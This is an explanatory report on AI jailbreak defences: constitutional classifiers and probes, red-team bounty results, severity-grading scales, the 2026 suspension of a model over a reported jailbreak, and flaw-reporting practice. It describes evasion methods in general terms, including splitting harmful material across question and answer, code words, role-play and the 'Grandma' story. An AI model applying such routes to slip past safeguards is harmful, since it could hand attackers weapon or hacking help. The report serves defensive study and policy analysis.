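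In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic measured how much such a checker adds. They tested models on a sample of prompts that people had written to break a version of Claude protected by classifiers. A model without refusal training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts, and refusal training lowered that only to 14%. Adding a classifier on the input reduced it to 2%, and adding a second on the output reduced it to 0.5%. The attackers had been trying to get past the classifiers, often by changing what the question meant, so the 14% is a poor guide to how well refusal training handles attacks designed for it alone.

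A checker still can't tell whether a program is meant for testing one's own server or for an attack when the code is identical. The checker is usually a language model, so a disguise may mislead it too.

### Written rules and synthetic examples

Anthropic's classifiers take their name from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which content is allowed or forbidden. The rules for chemical weapons allow explanations of school chemistry and household products, but forbid help with obtaining or purifying restricted chemicals. The list of allowed content matters because a classifier trained only on forbidden examples might learn to block chemistry in general.

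A model without refusal training writes questions for every category in the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model filters out refusals. Anthropic then varies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also has a model invent new attacks, and adds harmless questions from contractors. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples instead of waiting to collect real ones.

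The input classifier reads the user's message before the model answers. The output classifier works while the model is writing. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. For an answer of T tokens, training minimises

L = λ × L(next token) + Σ L(y, pₜ), summed from t = 1 to T

Here y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and pₜ is the classifier's estimate of y after t tokens. The sum penalises estimates that are far from y. The first term trains the classifier to predict the next token, which helps preserve its general language ability, and λ sets the weight of that term.

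At the start of training, pₜ is the estimate at that token alone. It gradually changes to the highest estimate so far. This matches actual use, where the system can't resume an answer it has stopped.

### The paid attackers and the public test

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype through the bug bounty company HackerOne, and 183 actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a technique that worked on all ten. Sharma and colleagues estimated that participants spent over 3,000 hours on the attacks. None of the 113 reports submitted described a technique that produced answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model gave.

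The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, so the result showed that strong protection was possible but not that customers would accept that many refusals.

Willison was disappointed that the contest was only for universal jailbreaks, because one that worked on some of the questions could also reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because a non-expert would need reliable help with nearly every step of making a weapon. Their most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker had a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. That reasoning is sound for a novice who depends on the chatbot throughout, but Willison's objection still applies to an expert who lacks only one step and could do a lot with a partial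 jailbreak.

Anthropic then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers and a longer list of allowed content. It reduced the success rate of machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, which Anthropic said was not statistically significant. Running the classifiers increased the computing power needed by 23.7%.

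From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let the public try to jailbreak a system of this kind into answering eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their techniques to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000. Role-play was among the most successful strategies.

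Participants had two advantages over a real attacker. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the test. But a real attacker could keep going for longer than a week. In further paid testing of this generation of classifiers, attackers found four jailbreaks that worked on every target question, after an average of 27 hours each.

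The classifiers' main weakness was that they judged questions and answers separately, so attackers could split up or reword harmful material until neither the question nor the answer looked harmful on its own.

### Judging both sides together

The successor, which Anthropic described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* in January 2026, judges each answer together with the question that led to it. An answer in agreed code words may look harmless until the classifier also processes the message that set up the code. This "exchange classifier" used 50% more compute than the earlier pair, so the researchers looked for a way to run it only when necessary.

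Their solution was to screen all traffic with a linear probe, a very small classifier that uses the activations the main model has already computed. At each token it calculates

z = w · a + b

where a is the list of activations and the numbers in w and b come from training. A higher z means that the exchange is more likely to be harmful. The system averages z over neighbouring tokens so that one alarming word does not trigger it. The researchers estimated that a probe on one mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

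If the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a stronger classifier, which Anthropic built from Claude Haiku 4.5. It then combines the two scores:

z(final) = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

Suppose a novelist's poisoning scene scores 2 on the probe and −4 on the classifier. The weighted final score is (0.55 × 2) + (0.45 × −4) = −0.7. If the system blocks only scores above 0, the novelist gets the scene and never notices the second check. Combining the scores works well because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, whereas two ordinary classifiers more often miss the same attacks.

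The table compares the four systems the researchers tested. A serious vulnerability here means an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight target questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, newly calibrated | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
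| Exchange classifier alone | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two separate classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system's cost is its clearest advantage. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing at roughly 1%, down from 23.7%.

There is weaker evidence that the final system is also harder to break. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. But if the first and final systems were equally strong, chance would produce a difference at least this favourable to the final one about one time in seven. The systems also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

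Paid participants also did not find a universal jailbreak in the version with two separate classifiers, but experts outside the bounty programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### Thresholds and the safety margin

A classifier produces a score, and the developer decides how high the score must be before the system blocks anything. Suppose the school library adds a classifier that scores answers from 0 to 1 for spoilers. With a threshold of 0.9, it might catch 70 of 100 spoilers and block one of 1,000 harmless answers. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 might catch 95 of the spoilers but block 40 of the harmless answers. Because the same classifier can produce either result, a catch rate means little without the false refusal rate at the same threshold.

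Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false refusals. For example, the classifiers could add no more than half a percentage point to the refusal rate on real multi-message conversations. They then tried many combinations of input and output thresholds and chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits.

When misuse could be catastrophic, a developer may accept many more false refusals by using a safety margin, which Anthropic explains lets a request through only if it looks clearly safe. The margin also makes small jailbreaks less valuable, because a technique that barely gets past the classifier will probably unlock material in the margin rather than the dangerous material beyond it.

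Claude Fable 5 had such a wide margin at its launch in June 2026 that it blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends this as a way to release the model for other uses weeks or months earlier. Anthropic later rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained the classifier. In August it reported that the update had reduced these blocks by about 85%. People asking about symptoms or lab results benefited most, while requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the less capable model.

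A developer can also reduce interruptions by allowing more kinds of requests. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards in its coding tool. Part of that reduction came from letting the model look for software vulnerabilities, which the earlier safeguards had blocked, so the figure reflects both a more accurate classifier and a more permissive policy.

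### False refusals per million requests

At a rate of 0.38%, a million harmless requests would produce 3,800 false refusals. At 0.05%, they would produce 500:

1,000,000 × 0.0038 = 3,800

1,000,000 × 0.0005 = 500

The new design accounts for only part of this improvement. When the researchers set new thresholds for the first-generation system, it refused 0.073% of traffic. Most of the drop from 0.38% to 0.05% therefore came before the change of design. The two rates also come from different measurements. The 0.38% was an increase over the refusals of an unprotected model in 5,000 conversations, while the 0.05% was the share of all requests that the successor flagged during a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic.

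The probe sent about 5.5% of that traffic to the stronger classifier. Out of a million requests, about 55,000 would get this second check and about 500 would be refused, so more than 99% of the flagged requests would be answered as usual.

The average also doesn't show whose requests are wrongly refused. If 1% of a million requests concerned chemistry and all 500 false refusals fell on them, 5% of chemistry requests would be wrongly refused and no others would be. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in refusals for chemistry questions.

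Because real attacks are rare, most flags could be mistakes even with an accurate classifier. Suppose ten requests in a million sought help with a weapon, and the classifier flagged all ten along with 500 harmless requests. About 2% of the flagged requests would be real attacks. A developer can block a single answer on that evidence but needs more before closing an account.

### Reviewing accounts and keeping data

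Some of that further evidence comes from looking at several conversations together. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question might be innocent, but together they could point to a planned attack.

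According to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic "offboards" people who consistently try to jailbreak Claude. When another company builds a product on OpenAI's models, OpenAI can block one of that company's users without blocking the others. It can't currently reverse such a block, even one made by mistake. It also relies on the company to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

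Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025, but that total covers every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so it doesn't measure jailbreaking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives a better idea of what investigators can find. It describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from dating fraud to espionage. In one case, criminals used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and a review that relied on the name on the account would have blamed the key's owner.

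Investigators can also remain unsure of a user's intent after a review. The New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had banned accounts whose users evaded its regional restrictions and hid the purpose of their biological research. One scientist asked for help with a grant application for experiments on the chikungunya virus. Anthropic did not name the researchers, partly because it was unsure of their aims.

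Reviews of this kind require stored conversations, so Anthropic began keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. Many businesses objected because they handle medical records, legal advice or financial data that they have promised not to leave with an outside supplier. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models, and some regulated companies could not adopt them.

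Both developers have responded with systems that can monitor conversations without giving the developer access to the content. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated checks across related conversations. The data is either stored on the customer's infrastructure or encrypted with keys the customer controls, and OpenAI learns only the type and severity of a problem. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the customer can also store the data, and the customer's staff review the warnings.

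These designs address much of the objection from large companies, but they make it harder to investigate a customer who is the attacker. OpenAI's staff would have to act on a label without reading the conversation, and Anthropic's system would send the warning to the customer. The designs work better against an outsider with a stolen password, whom the customer also wants to catch.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic's advice came from a self-selected group of large buyers. OpenAI's system does not cover ordinary ChatGPT subscribers. The CX Today headline is also overstated, because Anthropic's *Covered Models* still gave 30 days as the default in November 2026, with a temporary exemption for eligible companies. The exemption applies only to stored data, and the classifiers still check every request.

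### Verified access for professionals

A developer can allow more dangerous work if it knows who is asking, because checking the user's identity provides information that the message lacks. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) announced such a scheme for security work.

Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that by April OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, and had made a more permissive model for them. Access to the strongest tools is much narrower. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, would receive the full cybersecurity abilities of OpenAI's Astra model. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, to vetted security staff and life scientists.

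One objection to these schemes is that they favour established institutions. An independent researcher or a small hospital abroad may have just as good a reason to use the tools but less chance of getting them. At launch, Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain US organisations. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to admit more partners at home and abroad, and that everyone else can use its other models in the meantime. Those models help with routine work, but they leave an excluded researcher with a weaker tool than a competitor who has access.

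Verification can also become a condition for ordinary use. In *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI told developers whose accounts were affected by its safeguards that they could regain access to GPT‑5.3‑Codex by joining the trusted scheme. It acknowledged that this would not suit everyone and planned, in most cases, to judge individual requests instead of whole accounts.

Users who pass an identity check still have to follow the rules and need monitoring, because a qualified tester can misuse the tools and a criminal can steal a tester's password.

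### Patches and bounties

When someone reports a working jailbreak, a developer that runs its own model can generate new examples, retrain the classifier and deploy it to every user at once. Anthropic did this within weeks of Amazon researchers reporting a way round Fable 5's safeguards, though the new classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company said it was setting up a team to watch the main channels for such reports around the clock.

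Bounties give people a reason to report a jailbreak instead of selling or publishing it. In 2025, a researcher received $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that Anthropic then patched. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned its bounty for universal biological jailbreaks into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. OpenAI may also pay smaller amounts for partial successes, which partly answers Willison's objection. A bounty does little to deter someone who wants a biological weapon, but it can let the developer patch a jailbreak before that person finds it.

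### Models with public weights

All of these protections depend on the developer controlling the computers that run the model. With an open-weight model, users can run a private copy and leave out any classifier that the developer publishes alongside it. The developer can't review accounts, keep conversations or check who is using the copy. It also can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, so a bounty may improve the next version while the old one remains vulnerable.

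A business that hosts an open-weight model for customers can protect its service with the same classifiers and monitoring, but a determined attacker can download the model and run it without them. Similarly, one attacker in the Cisco Talos logs switched to an uncensored model after meeting resistance.

A closed model's abilities can also spread to open models through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. Developers sometimes collect these answers through thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic treats distillation as a safety risk because someone could release the copied abilities without adequate safeguards. Fable 5.1 has stronger measures against distillation, but they can only make it harder.

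When OpenAI launched its trusted access scheme, it expected many models with strong cybersecurity skills, including open-weight ones, to become widely available. It therefore argued for giving defenders its best tools early, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had comparable models that nobody was monitoring.

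## Grading severity and the 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5

Someone has to judge how serious a jailbreak is before a developer decides how quickly to patch it or a government decides whether to intervene. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was, and the public lost access to Claude Fable 5 for almost three weeks.

### From release to suspension

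Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same model, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. Anyone could use Fable 5, so only its safeguards prevented the public from using Mythos-level hacking capabilities.

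Pliny the Liberator made the first jailbreak claim almost at once. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that the hacker claimed to have used several AI agents to get useful information about cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. Anthropic replied that some of the published answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information. In its view, the hacker had got the model past its conversational refusals, but the separate classifiers that guard against the worst risks had kept working.

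A screenshot can't settle that dispute because blocked requests go to an older model, so a genuine screenshot could show that model's answer instead of Fable 5's. Pliny also published what was supposedly Fable 5's system prompt, but Anthropic publishes its system prompts and does not treat revealing one as a security risk.

A more consequential report reached the government privately. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), officials heard within days that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model. Anthropic mentions only Amazon in its account.

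At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. CNAS called this the first use of export control powers to restrict an AI model.

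### The government's case

The administration explained little in public. It attributed the report to a "highly credible trusted partner", and CNAS wrote that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reported that a senior official complained that the company's "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust. The official therefore objected at least partly to how Anthropic had responded, rather than to what the jailbreak could do.

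There is a reasonable argument for acting quickly. Anthropic itself considered the underlying model too dangerous to release widely without strong safeguards. When officials first hear of a way around those safeguards, they can't know how much it unlocks, and restoring a model is easier than undoing a cyberattack. Recent tests also gave them reason to worry. In April, the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 within six hours. CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation, adds that the institute jailbroke Fable 5 within hours in single exchanges and within days in longer, more autonomous tasks.

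Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. This is compatible with CNAS's account of the institute's technique, which CNAS does not describe as universal. Timm and colleagues did not find a universal jailbreak for the model in their summer tests either.

However, the directive was a poor fit for the problem. A ban on foreign nationals would not have stopped an American attacker, and everyone lost access to the model only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals.

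### A request to fix some code

Anthropic said the reported technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it. On June 12, the company said it had seen a demonstration of the technique that exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. In a fuller account on June 30, it added that the model had also, in one case, written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

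Anthropic then tested whether other models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT‑5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit could reproduce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The company concluded that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work, which Fable 5's safeguards blocked as a precaution.

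These tests are strong evidence that the answers in the report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. They are weaker evidence about the technique, because they cover only what it had already produced. Someone who used the same request on harder code might have obtained something that no weaker model could find. Anthropic also ran the tests itself, when it had a strong interest in getting its product back.

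By Anthropic's description, the request contained no disguise, which is unusual for a jailbreak. A programmer trying to fix a program would write much the same thing. The model has to find flaws before it can fix them, and a list of flaws is also useful to an attacker.

Anthropic has since published the four categories its cybersecurity classifiers are meant to distinguish, which are prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. A request to fix flaws could belong to any of the last three. Fixing simple or already identified flaws is benign. Finding flaws that other models can also find is low-risk dual use, and the classifiers let some of it through. Finding flaws that no other widely available model can find is high-risk dual use, which the classifiers are supposed to block. The right category depends on what is wrong with the code, which a classifier may be unable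 to detect until the model has examined it.

Anthropic's defence is weakest on the exploit. Writing one goes beyond tidying up code, and Anthropic's list classes exploit development as high-risk, so the safeguards seem to have let through something they were meant to block. Defenders do write such demonstrations to confirm that a flaw is real, and the results from weaker models suggest that this one did little harm.

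Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release a new model. That would follow if the government applied the rule to every model, since all of them have narrow jailbreaks. But the government could have applied a stricter rule only to the few models with exceptional hacking skills. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the law to set out a transparent process.

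On the public evidence, the jailbreak was minor and the suspension was out of proportion to it. The complaint about Anthropic's conduct is harder to judge, because neither side has published a detailed record of what they told each other between the report and the directive.

### The price of getting the model back

The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on Fable 5 four days later. Users regained access to Fable 5 on July 1.

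By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company said that the few answers that got through might contain some information, but not enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies only to that technique and doesn't show how often the classifier would catch a different one. Anthropic also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, experts in the department that issued the directive thought well of the safeguards the directive was responding to.

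False refusals during ordinary coding and debugging rose as a result, though Anthropic did not say by how much. The company itself said the technique had given attackers nothing new, so the extra refusals probably added little security, though they may have helped to end the suspension.

Anthropic also offered the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for research. It promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share the resulting safeguards for independent testing.

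### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic outlined a severity scale when it announced Fable 5's return and published a fuller draft within days. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, had reported on the draft by July 3. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners were helping to develop the scale.

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS‑0 (informational), CJS‑1 (low), CJS‑2 (medium), CJS‑3 (high) and CJS‑4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. With a factor of three, for example, a critical jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a low one. A jailbreak's level depends on its scores on four axes.

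| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the output takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools or weaker models can do the same | The output greatly speeds up even an expert, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets or types of attack the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many |
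| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain, also called uplift, concerns expertise in security, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill with language models. A technique that takes an experienced jailbreaker a week to reproduce but reveals a flaw no security expert had found would score high for capability gain and low for ease. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because an attacker may need an expert to pick out the correct answers.

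If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS‑0, however easy or well known it is. Otherwise, Anthropic adds the four scores to get a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower.

Simple addition can underrate a jailbreak that is extreme in only one respect. If every axis ran from 0 to 4 with equal weight, a secret, unreliable technique that exposed one catastrophic flaw could score 4 for capability gain and 0 for everything else. A mediocre technique that scored 1 on each axis would have the same total. Reviewers could therefore raise the level for a new critical flaw in widely used software, a weakness that would take a long time to patch, or a jailbreak that became more dangerous when combined with others still unfixed.

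Reviewers can't lower the provisional level, so a developer can't use general reassurances to reduce the severity of an embarrassing result. This protection is limited when the developer also assigns the scores, because a capability gain score of zero ends the process immediately.

### The same answer in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that was publicly disclosed in December 2021. In its hypothetical example, someone jailbreaks a model into finding the flaw that month, and no other tool or model can find it. The jailbreak would be serious because it would give an attacker a capability they couldn't get elsewhere.

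If someone jailbroke a present-day model into finding Log4Shell, the jailbreak would be CJS‑0 because every vulnerability scanner now detects the flaw, so the capability gain would be zero. The model's output would be essentially the same as before scanners could detect the flaw, but the tools available for comparison have improved.

A severity grade therefore needs a date, and an old grade may be too high. The comparison can also lower grades while the overall danger rises. If one company released a very capable model with weak safeguards, its rivals could point out that attackers already had those abilities, and jailbreaks of their own models would receive lower grades.

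By Anthropic's tests, the technique that led to the suspension would have a capability gain of zero or close to it. Anthropic had defended itself by comparing the model with weaker ones, and then made that comparison the first step of its scale. That is a reason for someone else to check the scores, but the idea does not depend on Anthropic's interests, since CNAS, which does not sell models, had already proposed considering whether a jailbreak unlocks abilities that are available elsewhere.

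### Rival ways of grading

CNAS called this criterion "unlocks" and added three others: universality, depth and diffusion. Universality and diffusion resemble Anthropic's breadth and discoverability. Depth, which has no direct equivalent on the CJS scale, measures whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task that the model carries out on its own. An attack that stops working after one answer is much less useful for a complex operation.

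CNAS also wanted the government to do the grading. Under its proposal, CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce a reported jailbreak, test it on models from several companies and match the response to the risk. Responses could range from a patch to identity checks to, in the worst cases, withdrawal of public access.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also proposed a framework for grading jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws. The framework's criteria include capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which are close to three of Anthropic's axes. The main advance may be that the forum includes OpenAI, which Anthropic had not named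 as a partner for its own draft.

Microsoft grades AI vulnerabilities by their effect on security. A prompt injection that steals another user's data is "critical" if it requires no click from that user and "important" if it does. Microsoft gives harmful content no severity rating and only classes it as in or out of scope for investigation. It considers how detailed the answer is and whether the information is available elsewhere, but a jailbreak that produced new help with a weapon and one that produced profanity could both be classed only as "in scope".

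0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, uses a formula. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives a score from 0 to 10:

score = 10 × (0.25 × V + 0.15 × M + 0.3 × R + 0.3 × F)

V is the share of tested companies whose models are affected, and M is the share of tested models that are affected. R is the share of forbidden subjects on which the technique works, and F is the average quality of the output, from 0 to 1. In 0DIN's example, a technique affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects, and produces output with an average quality of 0.8, which gives it a score of 6.95.

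The formula does not measure what an attacker could get from other tools, so a jailbreak that revealed Log4Shell would not lose points once scanners could detect the flaw. Unlike Anthropic's breadth axis, the formula gives more points to techniques that work on several companies' products. Those techniques are harder to eliminate because every affected company has to act. 0DIN also excludes techniques that work only on models from xAI, Mistral and Cohere, because it considers those models too willing to break the rules already.

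### Scoring the Grandma jailbreak

Anthropic designed its scale for cyber risks, so applying it to a napalm recipe is only an illustration. The capability gain would be zero or close to it, because the general composition of napalm was public long before chatbots existed. Nobody is known to have checked whether Clyde's version was correct, either. Under Anthropic's rules, a zero for capability gain would end the scoring at CJS‑0.

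The other three scores would have been much higher. Breadth would score well because users adapted the story to malware and Windows keys, and ease of weaponisation would too because a single message in ordinary language was enough to jailbreak Clyde. Discoverability would get the top score once the screenshot spread. The best-known jailbreak would still receive the lowest grade, because its ease and fame matter little if an attacker gains nothing from the answer.

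That grade applies to Clyde's 2023 answer. If the same bedtime story got a model with Mythos-level skills to write an attack that no other tool could produce, the capability gain would be high and the other scores would raise the severity further.

0DIN's formula gives a very different result. In Shimony and Dvash's 2024 results, models from four of five developers were vulnerable, so V and M are both 0.8. If the story worked on two of three subjects and the output quality was 50%, the score would be 6.7 out of 10. With useless output it would still score 5.2, although 0DIN would not pay for it, because submissions must also meet a minimum standard on one of its test subjects. The formula measures how widely a technique works better than it measures how much harm the technique could do.

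### Who may report a jailbreak, and to whom

A developer can grade a jailbreak only if someone reports it. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, warned that many independent researchers did not report the flaws they found, or told only one company when several were affected. These researchers lacked legal protection and an obvious place to send a report. The paper proposed a standard report form, legal wording to protect good-faith research, bounties, and a coordination centre that would pass reports to everyone affected.

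Much of this was still missing in August 2026, according to an article in AI Frontiers by Rich Barton-Cooper of the research programme MATS and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Researchers who wanted to report one involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons first had to be admitted to a private programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms barred them from revealing even jailbreaks the company had already fixed, unless it gave express consent. OpenAI's non-disclosure terms covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. A researcher whose technique worked on both companies' models might not be allowed to report it to both.

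Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google argued that such problems needed long-term work across several disciplines and pointed users to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found no way to describe a technique or learn whether anyone had acted on the report. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper had emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, including redacted evidence that it produced clear instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

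Both writers have a stake, since Gleave's organisation tests models for developers and Barton-Cooper's report went unanswered. One ignored email can't show how a company treats reports in general, but the written terms of the bounty programmes support the main complaint. The article suggests that legal liability may add to the problem, because a company that records a danger creates evidence that someone could later use against it in court.

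After the suspension, Anthropic set up a more open channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit a report without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies and publish the findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why it is much more open than the biological one. That is plausible, but there may be another reason. Security researchers have decades of experience with publishing software flaws so that defenders can fix them, but there is no equivalent fix to protect people from a newly published way of making a biological weapon.

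For the longer term, the article proposes an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, notify every affected company and the relevant authorities at the same time, and allow publication after a limited period. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE‑AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI flaws into CERT's process. CERT's notice about nested fiction included a statement from only one developer, which suggests that this approach has limits.

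The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes an arrangement, announced in March 2025, for member companies to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The arrangement could help one member fix a jailbreak that another has found, but it doesn't give independent researchers anywhere to report one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish how much its members use the arrangement.

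### When publication helps

Publishing a working jailbreak before the developer has fixed it gives attackers a head start. It also raises the jailbreak's severity grade, because a technique that scored 0 for discoverability while a trusted researcher kept it secret would score the maximum once it was published. Some researchers publish anyway to force the developer to act, and they are more likely to do so if it ignores private reports.

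Patching a model lowers the risk, but the same technique may still work on another company's model or on open-weight copies. That is a good reason to notify other developers before publishing and to leave out the exact prompt.

Researchers can often explain a weakness without giving attackers the means to exploit it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from the benchmarking group MLCommons, limits the detail of its methods and findings so that other scientists can examine them without attackers gaining much. AI Frontiers similarly proposes keeping full prompts and harmful answers confidential, while letting researchers describe their work in general terms once the weakness is fixed or a deadline passes.

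In June 2026, the public had to choose between a company's description of the Amazon report and an unnamed official's complaint about the company. Even a limited account from an independent tester would have helped. Without publishing the prompt, the tester could have reported which kinds of flaw the technique exposed, whether it also worked on harder code, and which other models could do the same.
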